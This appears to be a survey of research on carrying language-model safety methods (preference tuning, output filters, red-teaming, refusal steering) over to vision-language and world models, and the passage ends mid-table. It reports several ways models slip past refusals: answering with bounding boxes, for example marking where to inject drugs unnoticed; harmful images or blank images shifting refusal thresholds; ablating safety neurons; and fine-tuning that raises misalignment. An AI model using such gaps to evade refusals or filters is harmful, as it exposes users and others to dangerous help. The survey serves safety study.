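# Applying language-model alignment and control methods to vision-language models and world models

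## The methods, the models and three meanings of transfer

Language-model developers rely on a few techniques to keep their models useful and safe. Preference tuning trains a model on judgements of which of two answers is better. Output filtering leaves the model unchanged and puts a classifier between it and the user. In red-teaming, people or other models search for inputs that make a system behave badly. The ideas behind preference tuning and red-teaming are older than today's language models, but chatbot developers use versions adapted to models that take in and produce text.

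Many systems no longer fit that description. A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text. A world model predicts how an environment will change, usually given an action. For example, it might predict where a cup will end up if a robot arm pushes it to the left. People often ask whether the older techniques "transfer" to such models, but the word has at least three meanings, and the same experiment can show transfer in one sense but not in another.

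### What each method needs

Preference tuning normally starts from a model that already follows instructions. The model writes two replies to the same prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. A common next step is to train a reward model on a dataset of these choices. The reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs a single score instead of a next word. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the training loss as −log σ(r(y_w|x) − r(y_l|x)), where r(y|x) is the score of reply y to prompt x, y_w is the preferred reply, y_l is the rejected one, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred reply's score rises relative to the other's.

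In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely, while a penalty keeps the model near its starting point. In a popular variant, group relative policy optimization, the model writes a batch of replies to one prompt, and the algorithm judges each reply by how many standard deviations its score lies above or below the batch average. Direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model and trains directly on the preference pairs. Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025) explain in *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization* that adding images changes little in the formal description of either method. The model's state at each step now includes the image as well as the prompt and the words so far, and its action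 is still to choose the next word.

In practice, someone must be able to tell which of the two outputs is better. With an image involved, the annotator must check each reply against the picture, which takes more work. One dataset that Nguyen and colleagues describe took a team of 58 annotators and domain experts two months. If the output is a string of motor commands, a person may not be able to judge it without first watching what it does.

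A content filter checks the user's input, the model's output or both against a written policy, and blocks whatever breaks it. Filters are part of what researchers call control, meaning measures that act at run time from outside the trained model. A text filter can enforce a policy only when the violation shows up in the text it checks. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, asked models harmful questions about photographs, requesting either a written answer or a bounding box, the coordinates that mark out a region of the picture. One model refused to say in writing which part of a room someone could use to inject drugs unnoticed, but returned the box [0, 292, 182, 692] when asked for coordinates. A filter on the output alone would have only four integers to check, though a filter on the input could still catch the question. Software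 often uses such boxes directly, so an agent clicks on the region or a robot moves towards it without a person reading anything first.

To red-team a chatbot, a tester sends a prompt and records whether the reply is harmful. The test can stop there if the harm is in the reply itself. But a robot's first movement changes what its camera sees next, which affects its second decision, so a tester who checks only one output can miss a failure that takes ten steps to develop. Catching that failure requires a closed-loop test, in which the system's actions change what it observes.

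### How an image gets into a language model

The usual vision-language model has three parts. An image encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector. A projector, typically a small network, maps each vector into the same space as the language model's word vectors. The language model then processes image and text tokens in one sequence.

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually clean case because training changed only the projector. The encoder E turns an image x into patch vectors V = E(x), and the projector P turns these into Z = P(V). The backbone f then gives the probability of an answer a to a question q as f(a | [Z; emb(q)]), where emb(q) is the question's word vectors and the semicolon joins the two lists in order. The encoder had about 400 million parameters, the projector 50 million, and the backbone,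 the text-only model GLM-5.2, 743 billion. On MMMU-Pro, a hard benchmark of questions about images, the assembled model scored 56.8%. Without the picture it still scored 42.3%, against 12.2% for random guessing, so a fair part of the score on such tests comes from the backbone answering from the text alone.

This design leaves the backbone's weights unchanged, so any refusals its developers trained into it are still there. Lee and colleagues compared the average image token with the average text token by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The two averages were almost unrelated when they entered the backbone, with a similarity of 0.02, but the figure had risen to 0.46 by layer 12 and reached 0.91 by layer 77. A refusal learned from text therefore has to respond to image tokens that start out unlike text tokens and come to resemble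 them only as they pass through the network. This is one model, and similarity of averages is a crude measure, but the result suggests why refusals might or might not carry over to images.

Most developers do not freeze the backbone. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes late fusion as the dominant approach, in which developers join a pretrained language model to a vision encoder and then continue training on multimodal data. A natively multimodal model learns from images and text together from the beginning. This difference affects what "inherited" can mean. A tester can compare an adapted model's refusals with those of the language model it was built from. A native model has no such ancestor, so the question is whether safety training in text, given after the joint pretraining, extends to images.

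Native multimodal models often have no image encoder, but they can have one. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models and found no inherent advantage for late fusion over designs that drop the encoder. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, reached a different conclusion about the encoder after training everything from scratch on the same data and counting the compute of every training stage. An encoder trained alongside the backbone did as well as a pretrained one, but models with no encoder did worse on visual questions, even when the backbone was enlarged by the encoder's 0.4 billion parameters. They suspect that the earlier study set the encoder's learning rate too low, and they argue that averaging the loss hid the deficit in vision. Their controls are tighter, so it seems reasonable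 to side with them for now, at least for backbones of up to 6.4 billion parameters, the largest they trained. Developers have not settled on one approach. Kimi K3 trains its encoder from scratch, and some recent Gemma models have none.

### What counts as a world model

A world model has to do two things: boil its history down to a state, and predict from that state what an action will lead to. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, put this formally. Let h_t be everything the system has observed up to time t together with its earlier actions. An encoder computes an internal description, the latent state:

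z_t = e(h_t)

The model then gives a probability distribution over what follows if the system takes action a_t:

p(z_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t, c_t, d_t | z_t, a_t)

The terms are the next latent state, the next observation, the reward, a safety cost, and a variable for events such as the end of an episode. A model may predict only some of these. It can predict the results of a whole sequence of actions by feeding its own predictions back in, which researchers call a rollout. The latent state is a learned summary, and it may not keep the information that matters for safety. For example, two histories can justify the same reward prediction but differ in a detail that determines which action is safe.

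The definition excludes policies, which map a situation to an action, whereas a world model maps a situation and an action to consequences. Video generators are harder to classify, because people often call them world models. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) reserves the term for models whose predictions support planning, control, simulation, evaluation or data generation, so producing plausible footage is not enough to qualify.

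Within that boundary the designs differ mainly in what they predict.

- **Latent state-space models** predict the next compact state. PlaNet used one to plan from camera pixels, and Dreamer learned behaviour from trajectories imagined in such a state. A person who wants to know whether the state contains the pedestrian cannot simply look.
- **Value-equivalent models** predict only what a planner needs. MuZero learns transitions, rewards and values for a tree search and never reconstructs an observation.
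- **Video-generating models** predict future frames. Genie, for example, produces environments that respond to a user's actions. People can watch the output, though a convincing video may still get the physics wrong.
- **Joint-embedding models** predict learned features of a video instead of its pixels. As *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) explains, the V-JEPA models learn by filling in the features of masked stretches of video. They meet the formal definition only once someone adds actions, as V-JEPA 2-AC does.
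- **Combined world-action models** predict futures and choose actions in one network. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) can serve as a vision-language model, a video generator, a predictor of an action's results or a robot policy, depending on which inputs and outputs the user selects.

The categories overlap, and other lists divide them differently. Wang and colleagues have no separate joint-embedding family but add one for spatial models such as OccWorld, which predicts which parts of the space around a car will be occupied. The choice between hidden states and video is partly a trade-off. According to *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026), latent models make planning efficient but are hard to interpret, while video models stay closer to the real world but require a lot of computation.

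World models with the same architecture can be used in different ways. In planning, a search procedure queries the model while the system runs, compares candidate action sequences and picks one. In learning from imagined experience, a policy trains on the model's rollouts and may never use the model again after training. A filter on the world model's outputs would then have nothing to check at deployment, although the policy would keep any bias it picked up. Developers also use world models to evaluate other systems, by simulating how a candidate policy would behave or by generating test situations for it. In all of these uses, the prediction usually goes first to another program rather than to an annotator comparing two paragraphs.

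### Three meanings of transfer

Inherited behaviour is the kind of transfer that requires the least work from developers. Something the model learned from text also appears with images, without further training. Developers rely on this because unsafe multimodal data is much harder to collect than unsafe text. According to *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026), multimodal models typically get their safety from the language backbone and receive little safety training of their own. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten vision-language models with harmful written requests. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, refused 97.0% of them without a picture and 98.1% with a harmful picture. When the harm was in the photograph and the text only asked for the steps of the activity shown, refusal rates ranged from 10% to 93%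 depending on the model. Some of these models may have had safety training on images, so the figures could overstate how much safety is inherited from text.

Data transfer means that training on text improves behaviour on images or video. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *MSRL*, wanted to build a better multimodal reward model without collecting more multimodal judgements. They trained first on 400,000 text preference examples, then on 20,000 examples with captions in place of the images or videos, and finally on 20,000 with the actual images or videos. Accuracy on VL-RewardBench, which measures agreement with human preferences about images, reached 75.9%, against 66.6% for a comparable model trained only on the multimodal data. Without the text stage, accuracy was 68.8%, so most of the gain disappeared.

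The benefit is uneven, however. In the *BaseReward* experiments, a reward model trained on 63,000 text-only pairs averaged 71.5 on multimodal benchmarks, compared with 64.0 for one trained on MMPR, a multimodal set of two million pairs. But on the part of VL-RewardBench that tests for hallucination, the text-trained model scored 62.6% and the MMPR-trained model 95.5%. This is roughly what one would expect, since text pairs can teach a model a good deal about sound reasoning but not whether a reply matches a picture. Zhang and colleagues also found that adding multimodal data did not improve results on text-only benchmarks.

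Method transfer requires only that the same algorithm work once it has data from the new domain. The bounding-box study is a good example, and it also shows that transfer can succeed in one of the three senses and fail in another. It used supervised fine-tuning on example refusals rather than preference tuning, but the logic is the same. Across five models, the average refusal rate on one set of harmful requests was 62.9% when the request called for a written answer and 19.4% when it called for a point or a box. Refusal therefore carried over fairly well to requests with images, but largely failed when the form of the output changed.

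Shayegani and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on different sets of safety data. All the sets included images, but they differed in whether the requests called for a written answer or a bounding box.

| Safety data used in fine-tuning | Harmful requests refused, box requested | Harmful requests refused, text requested | Harmless requests refused on a separate benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7% | 78.0% | 15.3% |
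| Text form only | 1.8% | 86.5% | 27.3% |
| Box form only | 94.2% | 95.6% | 55.0% |
| Both | 96.5% | 92.9% | 24.7% |

More safety data in text form made the model safer in its written answers but, if anything, less safe when it answered with boxes. A test of written answers alone would have shown only the improvement. The same procedure with box-form data worked very well and also carried over to written answers, though on its own it left the model refusing more than half of a set of harmless requests. The algorithm therefore transferred even though the text-form data did not. In the box-form training, the researchers trained only the language backbone and left the image encoder and projector frozen.

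A latent world model like Dreamer has no language backbone, so it has no refusals to inherit, and a dataset of preferred chat replies has no obvious place in its training. That leaves method transfer, which requires someone to collect judgements about predicted futures or the behaviour they lead to. The other two meanings of transfer apply again to a combined model such as NVIDIA's Cosmos 3, but it processes language tokens with one set of parameters and the tokens for generated video and actions with another. The two sets interact through shared attention in each layer, so a refusal learned on the language side would have to reach the robot's actions through that attention.

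## Whether refusals learned from text survive the addition of images

The argument for expecting a vision-language model to inherit its refusals is simple:

1. Developers trained the language backbone to refuse harmful requests.
2. Image tokens pass through the same backbone as text tokens.
3. A harmful image should therefore set off the same refusal as harmful text.

For the conclusion to hold, the backbone would have to represent a picture of a weapon much as it represents the word "weapon", and whatever produces the refusal would have to respond to that representation. The list includes neither condition, and passing images and text through the same layers doesn't guarantee either one.

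### The backbone's own refusals

Some models refuse weakly even without images, so they have little refusal behavior to carry over when images are added. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent 655 harmful text-only requests to 17 open vision-language models. They tested five of the models with reasoning mode both on and off, for a total of 22 settings. Refusal rates ranged from 48.2% for Pixtral-12B to 99.2% for Qwen3.5-9B.

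*Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports that several earlier studies compared backbones before and after training on images and found that they had lost very little safety on text. So at least in those older models, the main problem doesn't seem to be that this training overwrites the refusals.

### A blank image changes the threshold

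Zhang and colleagues next attached a blank white image to each request. They did the same with 1,319 harmless requests worded to sound risky. They needed both sets because a refusal rate alone can't distinguish a model that has become better at spotting harm from one that has become more cautious about everything. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones, and let z convert a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Then:

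d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

The measure d′ is how well the refusals separate harmful from harmless requests, and c is the refusal threshold, with a lower c meaning more refusals. With the blank image, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's refusal rate fell from 97.5% to 93.4% on harmful requests and from 50.8% to 27.8% on harmless ones. Its d′ barely changed, from 1.97 to 2.08, while c rose from −1.00 to −0.46, so its refusals separated the two sets about as well as before, but its threshold for refusing was higher.

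The threshold moved clearly in 17 of the 22 settings, becoming stricter in ten and looser in seven. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 40.0% of the harmless requests without the image and 74.1% with it. One version of LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, refused 61.8% of the harmful requests without the image and 29.3% with it. An ordinary photograph had nearly the same effect as a blank image in most settings, while filler text of the same length mostly did not. The newest models in the test, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.8-27B, showed no clear shift with the blank image.

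In most settings the image came after the request. These models process input from left to right, so a later image cannot alter the internal states at the request's tokens. Refusal still changed in these settings, so the image must act at the end of the input or during the answer, when the model either refuses or starts to help.

These results seem to contradict Li and colleagues, who concluded after testing ten models that refusal depends mainly on the text of the query. Zhang and colleagues call that conclusion incorrect. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of requests. Li and colleagues kept only requests that at least eight of their ten models refused as plain text, and they limited their conclusion to that set. When a model already refuses nearly all requests, a moderate shift in its refusal threshold changes few outcomes. Adding a blank image, for example, raised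 Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 96.9% to 98.5% on harmful requests, but from 50.3% to 77.6% on risky-sounding harmless ones. So the text determines the response in most blatant cases, but this isn't a general rule. With its reasoning mode off, MiMo-VL-7B refused 93.9% of harmful requests without an image and only 69.6% with a blank one.

### When the picture carries the harm

Li and colleagues tested what happens when the image contains harmful content by crossing eight image conditions with three types of query. The conditions were no image, a blank image, random noise, an ordinary photograph, a harmful scene, and the harmful request shown as plain type, handwriting or a poster. The query was either the harmful request, an unrelated harmless question, or a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity shown. With 472 harmful intents, this came to about 11,300 test items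 per model.

When the written query was harmful, five of the ten models refused more than 90% of the time regardless of the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the other five, refused 90.7% of these queries without an image but only 76.9% with an image of a harmful scene. In about half of the cases where adding the scene changed a refusal to compliance, the model referred to the image before complying.

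The neutral instruction tests inheritance better because all the harm is in the image. Refusal rates ranged from 61% to 100% when the picture contained the harmful request in plain type, compared with the earlier range of 10% to 93% for harmful scenes. All ten models refused the typed requests more often than the scenes. InternVL3.5-8B, for example, refused 89.2% of the typed requests and 57.8% of the scenes. The natural explanation is that the model reads the words in the picture, which then trigger the refusal behavior it learned from text. However, the typed text also states the request in full, while a scene leaves the user's intent unclear. Some of the gap may therefore come from ambiguity and would remain if a written description replaced the scene.

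When the unrelated harmless questions were paired with a harmful scene, models refused in 3.5% to 41.6% of cases. These rates measure over-refusal rather than missed harm, because a user who asks for a pasta recipe and attaches a disturbing picture should still get the recipe. Li and colleagues instead take them as a sign that harmful images alone rarely trigger refusal. An ordinary photograph sometimes had as large an effect as a harmful scene. Gemma-4-31B refused 1.8% of the harmless questions with no image, 17.4% with a harmful scene and 19.2% with an ordinary photograph.

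### Text neurons and visual neurons

Li and colleagues also searched the models, which ranged from 2 to 32 billion parameters, for the parts that refusal depends on. They defined a neuron as a single number that the backbone computes at a particular place in a particular layer. To measure a neuron's effect on refusal, they ablated it by replacing its value with its average on harmless requests, then recorded how far refusal fell.

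Searches using harmful text found between 48 and 130 safety neurons per model, averaging 88, or less than 0.01% of all neurons. Searches using harmful images found between zero and nine, even though they covered more of the network. Ablating the neurons found with text also lowered refusal on a separate set of harmful questions, by 2 to 21 percentage points. Ablating those found with images had a sizeable effect on images like the ones used in the search but very little on new ones. These neurons may just track features of that image collection, since 82.5% of its harmful pictures came from a single dataset.

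Ablating the text neurons lowered refusal by 20 points on average, from about 65% to 46%, when the harm was only in the image. With harmful written requests, refusal fell by 43 points, from about 92%. Neurons found using text alone therefore contribute to refusing harmful images, as the inheritance argument predicts, but less than they contribute to refusing harmful text. Ablating the visual neurons in the same image-only test changed refusal by anything from −6.9 to +24.0 points, with no consistent direction.

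In some models, ablation changed the wording of refusals more than the decision to refuse. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, mostly lost stock phrases such as "I cannot" but still refused in other words. The averages above come from a judge model that read the whole response, so they should be less sensitive to such changes in wording than a keyword count.

A separate analysis examined how many directions in the backbone's activations carry the refusal signal. Activations are the vectors of numbers passed from layer to layer, and a direction is a particular pattern of change across those numbers. The analysis reports about five directions for text and at least 50 for images, but the evidence is weaker than those numbers suggest. Removing five text directions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowered refusal by only 5 points, and removing 100 lowered it by 7, so the text effect levels off at around five directions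 but is very small. For images, removing five directions lowered refusal by 33 points and removing 50 lowered it by 53, but removing random directions also lowered it, by 11 and 25 points. After subtracting this random baseline, the image effect grew only from 22 to 28 points. The image effect grew further in three other Qwen models, but those results lack a comparable random baseline. The evidence supports the conclusion that image refusals are spread across more directions than text refusals, but it doesn't establish that they involve 50 separate directions.

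### Why joint pretraining did not close the gap

The same imbalance appeared in the four of the ten models that were natively multimodal, which might be expected to treat harm the same way in text and images. Qwen3.5-9B had 100 text safety neurons and nine visual ones, while Gemma-4-31B had 123 text safety neurons and no visual ones. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking also had no visual safety neurons, but it refused so few of the harmful images in the search set that there was little to find.

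The likely reason is that joint pretraining teaches a model what pictures show, while refusal is learned later, from safety examples that are mostly text. A model could then represent a dangerous scene without having learned to decline the request that goes with it. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but their behavioural results fit it. With the neutral instruction, natively multimodal models had both the highest refusal rate for harmful scenes (93.4%, Qwen3.5-9B) and the lowest (10.4%, GLM-4.1V). The thinking variant of Qwen3.5-9B refused 50.8%. Refusal therefore seems to depend less on whether a model was trained on images from the start than on what its developers did afterwards.

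### Where the refusal gets lost

An early explanation for why refusals fail when images are added was that images make the model represent harmful requests as safe. Zou and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B by comparing each picture with a written caption of it. A simple classifier using middle-layer activations told safe requests from unsafe ones with about 90% accuracy when the input was a caption, but only about 65% when it was the picture. When they trained the classifier on captions and tested it on pictures, it labelled about 70% of the unsafe requests as safe. Even blank images moved the activations towards the "safe" side, and the further a harmful image moved them, the more likely the model was to comply.

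Later work suggests that the direction of this shift depends on the model. In Gemma 3 4B, *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* found that both safe and unsafe images moved the activations towards refusal. The blank-image experiments also found shifts in both directions, sometimes within one model family. Two fine-tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B shifted in opposite directions, as did the instruct and thinking versions of Qwen3-VL-8B. A better description might be that adding any image produces an offset unrelated to what the image shows, and that fine-tuning helps determine the offset's direction.

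An offset doesn't explain every failure, because a model can also recognize a hazard and help anyway. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) separates these cases by classifying responses by whether they show awareness of the hazard and whether they withhold help. A response that does both is a genuine refusal, one that shows awareness but helps is informed compliance, one that refuses without showing awareness is a blind refusal, and one that does neither is deflection. An ordinary refusal rate counts genuine and blind refusals together. It therefore rises when a blank image makes a model stricter, even though the extra refusals can't come from seeing danger in the picture.

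*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-8B to requests that looked harmless as text. The model ignored the risky part of the image in 37% of them, and in the other 63% it responded to that part but raised no adequate safety concern. In one case it correctly identified a firearm, then gave general advice about swapping its parts. That is close to informed compliance, although a model can name an object without recognising why it is dangerous. In a pilot test, the safety rate was 98.3% when the harmful cue was in the text and 53.3% when it was in the image.

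They also measured attention, the weight the network gives to each token as it computes the next state. In the layers most involved in refusal, harmful words received 16.23% of the attention to text, while image tokens with harmful content received 2.98% of the attention to the image. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two percentages have different denominators and a picture may contain hundreds of background tokens.

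Video shows a similar pattern. *V-DEAL* (2026) measured how closely six models' activations matched the ones produced by refused requests. Harmful footage increased the match, but usually by less than explicitly harmful text did, and often by too little for the models to refuse reliably.

A model can also refuse to answer even though it has the relevant visual information. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, told three models to abstain whenever an answer was uncertain or not visible in the image. The models then declined questions they had answered before, but corrupting the image still changed their internal predictions, so the visual information had not disappeared. This study concerns uncertainty rather than harm, but it is another reason not to infer what a model detected in an image from whether it refused or complied.

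### Steering with a signal learned from text

If the backbone already has a refusal signal that images fail to trigger, researchers may be able to strengthen it without retraining the model. They do this by steering, which means adjusting the model's activations while it runs.

ShiftDC, the method of Zou and colleagues, tries to remove the part of the image's effect that makes a request look safer. The model first captions the picture. Let x_image be the activation for the request with the picture and x_caption the activation for the request with the caption, and let s be the average difference between safe and unsafe text. The method computes m = x_image − x_caption and replaces x_image with

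x_image − (m·s / ‖s‖²) s

This subtracts only the part of m that lies along s and leaves the rest of the visual information unchanged. It requires two extra passes through the model.

The method in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, called MARS, takes the average difference between refused and accepted text requests as its refusal direction d, scaled to length one. It then subtracts μ, the average activation for randomly coloured images, to cancel the general effect of having an image. If h is the current activation, the new one is

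h + α · max(0, (h − μ)·d) · d

where the method sets the strength α from the distance to the nearer of the two text averages. The maximum leaves an input unchanged if it lies on the accepting side. The correction for colour images matters a great deal. Without it, the steered Molmo2 model refused 99.2% of safe images, against 7.3% with it.

SRT, from Xiao and colleagues, starts with the difference between a model's activations on harmful text that it refuses and on risky image-text pairs that it fails to refuse. This difference gives a direction, taken from a layer just before the ones that produce refusals. SRT then keeps the model frozen and trains the direction to affect risky inputs more than harmless ones.

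| Method and model | Test | Result on harmful inputs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShiftDC, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Harmful requests rendered as images | Harmful answers fell from 69.3% to 39.7% | MM-Vet, a general image test, went from 30.5 to 30.4 |
| ShiftDC, Qwen3-VL-8B | Text and image each harmless alone | Harmful answers rose from 56.7% to 86.5% | MM-Vet fell from 64.4 to 63.6 |
| MARS, Qwen3-VL-8B | Captioning unsafe images | Refusals rose from 14.2% to 78.5% | Refusals of safe images rose from 0.1% to 2.2% |
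| MARS, Qwen3.5-9B | Captioning unsafe images | Refusals rose from 22.9% to 51.1% | MMMU, a test of reasoning about images, fell from 50.8% to 38.2% |
| SRT, Qwen3-VL-8B | SIUO, where harm depends on the combination | Unsafe answers fell from 46.7% to 19.8% | MME, another general image test, went from 2390 to 2389 |

The blank-image experiments may partly explain why harmful answers increased under ShiftDC. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct became stricter when it received an image, so cancelling the image's effect could remove refusals it would otherwise have made. This can't be the full explanation, though, because ShiftDC slightly reduced that model's unsafe answers on SIUO.

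MARS offers the clearest support for a shared refusal signal, because its refusal direction comes entirely from text. It also increased refusals on video, from 28.8% to 88.2% for Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% for InternVL3.5. How good the image result is depends partly on what one wants from a model, because the test asks for captions of unsafe pictures, which a content moderator or a blind user may have good reason to want.

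SRT made larger safety gains than ShiftDC when Xiao and colleagues compared them, but those gains aren't purely evidence that refusals learned from text carry over to images, because SRT's training used 300 image-text examples from VLSBench, a benchmark in which the danger is visible only in the picture. The fall in unsafe answers on VLSBench, from 34.1% to 1.5%, is therefore less informative than the SIUO result. On another test with harmless text and unsafe images, harmful answers fell only from 92.5% to 64.5%. SRT also assumes that the model already refuses harmful text reliably.

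However, SRT raised the share of SIUO answers that were both safe and helpful from 38.2% to 69.9%, so it did not work simply by making the model refuse everything. Retraining, by contrast, can make a model refuse many harmless requests. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* cites Rong and colleagues (2026), who found that fine-tuning on VLGuard, a set of image safety examples, raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's refusal rate for harmless requests on one benchmark from 21.0% to 95.0%.

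### Refusal after further fine-tuning

Even refusals that carry over to images may not last, because users often fine-tune open models for new tasks. *RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned two language models on harmless data, school mathematics problems, and found that both became substantially less safe, though training on harmful data reduced safety more. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same kind of loss in models that take sound as input, which could still detect harmful content internally after fine-tuning but refused it less often.

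In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) studied the more extreme case of harmful training data, using images. They fine-tuned Gemma3-4B on photographs of faces paired with racist answers, then asked it unrelated questions, some with images and some without. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for misalignment, a broader measure than failure to refuse, and they kept the worst of three answers to each question. The original model averaged 1.4 on the image questions. After fine-tuning, it averaged 70.7 on image questions and 41.2 on text questions.

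The difference was starkest when they trained fewer parameters. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights, and varied the rank, which sets the size of those matrices. At rank 8, the lowest they tried, the model scored 39.1 on image questions but only 1.2 on text questions, so a developer who tested it with text alone would have found almost nothing wrong.

The experiment can't establish that safety is more fragile with images, because all the harmful training examples contained a picture, so the image questions resembled the training data more closely than the text questions did. Training a version on harmful text alone would help to distinguish greater fragility from the effect of this resemblance. Gulati and Raval also report that a mixture with only 10% harmful data raised the image score to 39.12 ± 1.51. They give the same figure and margin of error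 for rank 8, so one of the two may be a copying mistake.

Attempts to repair the model helped only partly. Fine-tuning it again on about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated area lowered the image score from 70.7 to 40.8. Steering it away from the misaligned activations lowered the score to 50.4 at best, and the same steering strength at a slightly later layer lowered it only to 69.1.

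## Whether text safety data is enough when harm depends on an image

Suppose someone photographs a bottle of bleach next to an acidic toilet cleaner and asks a chatbot whether mixing them would clean better. The photograph is harmless, and the question would be fine for many pairs of products, but these two give off toxic gas when mixed. A model can only recognize the danger by combining the image with the question. This is joint harm, which arises only when an image and text that are each harmless alone are combined. Training a model to refuse dangerous text doesn't directly cover this case, because the text here isn't dangerous by itself.

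Joint harm arises when an image and text are harmless separately but harmful together. It differs from a harmful image with harmless text, such as a picture of illegal drugs with the question "How should I store this?", and from harmful text with a harmless image. If a user asks in writing how to make a toxic gas, a refusal learned from text can work without the picture. The HoliSafe benchmark separates these cases by labelling the image, the text and their combination, in that order, as safe (S) or unsafe (U) (*Reading, Not Manipulating*, 2026). Joint harm is SSU, a harmful image with harmless text is USU, and harmful text with a harmless image is SUU. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B gave harmful answers to 33% of the SUU examples, 57% of the SSU examples and 92% of the USU examples.

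Benchmark builders have to check that the harm in their examples comes from combining the image and the text. For *Can't See the Forest for the Trees* (2025), three annotators judged whether the image alone was unsafe, whether the text alone was unsafe, and whether the text was unsafe given the image. A pair stayed in the unsafe set only if the majority answers were no, no and yes. The benchmark also has a set of pairs in which the image or the text looks unsafe but the combination is safe, which is used to detect models that refuse too much. *MSTS* (2025) has 400 prompts that are unsafe only in combination, such as "Should I drink all of this?" with a photograph. When two models received the same prompts rewritten as text alone, they misunderstood fewer of them and gave fewer unsafe answers.

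### The case for training on text alone

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, argued that developers could skip image-text safety data. Whatever the input, the language backbone writes the answer, so it should be enough to teach the backbone not to write harmful text. They used unlearning, which trains a model to make certain outputs less likely. Their loss has three terms:

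−0.5 · L_harm + L_refuse + L_keep

L_harm is the ordinary next-word loss on a harmful answer to a harmful question, and the minus sign makes training lower that answer's probability. L_refuse is the same kind of loss on a refusal. L_keep is the KL divergence between the original and trained models' output distributions on normal questions, which measures how much they differ. The training data contained no images, and the image encoder and projector stayed frozen.

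In tests by Chakraborty and colleagues, unlearning with text alone cut the share of harmful answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B from 75.7% to 7.5% on one set of image-text attacks and from 37.5% to 1.8% on another. Unlearning with image-text data lowered the shares only to 28.5% and 21.0%, and it took 14.7 hours of training, compared with 2.2 for text alone. The researchers concluded that the images added no benefit.

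The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The image-text run used FigStep, a small collection of harmful instructions written out in images, while the text run used a dataset with much wider coverage. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on a more varied image-text collection, harmful answers on the first test fell to 7.9%, practically the same as with text. They also attribute the weak image-text result to narrow coverage. The study therefore shows that broad text data works better than narrow image-text data, but it doesn't show that images add nothing to safety training.

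### Leakage in the benchmarks

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, had a different objection: the popular tests gave the answer away in the text. If the picture shows a gambling scene and the question mentions an online gambling site, a model can refuse without looking at the picture. They call this visual safety information leakage. Let J be a safety judge, T the text and I the image. An unsafe pair leaks if

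J(T, I) = J(T)

that is, if the judge reaches the same verdict on the text alone as on the text with the image.

One measure of leakage compares the share of image-text pairs that the judge called unsafe with the share for which it also called the text alone unsafe. The two shares differed by less than one percentage point on all four datasets checked. On VLSafe, for example, they were 91.35% and 91.08%.

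A judge that ignored images would also produce a tiny difference. The judge here was a version of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, that accepts images. Hu and colleagues later gave it 100 unsafe answers to questions whose danger lay in the image, and it classified five as unsafe. However, they also repeated the leakage measurement with GPT-4o as the judge. The difference rose to as much as 4.95 points, but the text alone was still enough for at least 92% of the pairs that GPT-4o labelled unsafe. The leak is therefore real, but less complete than a difference of "under one point" suggests.

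Leakage may not explain all of the earlier success, though. In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' examples, the request described the items only as "the objects in the image", and the text-trained model identified them as drug paraphernalia and declined. But the request also mentioned escaping detection, which is suspicious whatever the image shows.

To remove the leak, Hu and colleagues built VLSBench, a benchmark of 2,241 image-question pairs. They started from harmful questions, had GPT-4o rewrite them so that the text no longer revealed the danger, and paired them with generated or existing images. One example pairs a picture of drugs and syringes with a question about getting fast results with "this equipment". Many of the pictures contain weapons, drugs or violence, so VLSBench largely tests harmful images with harmless text, and only partly tests joint harm in the strict sense.

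### The same training on both kinds of test

Hu and colleagues then compared training methods on JailbreakV, a leaky benchmark, and on their own benchmark. They measured safety rates, the share of risky inputs that the model refuses or answers with a suitable warning.

| Model | Safety training | JailbreakV | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 51.07% | 6.60% |
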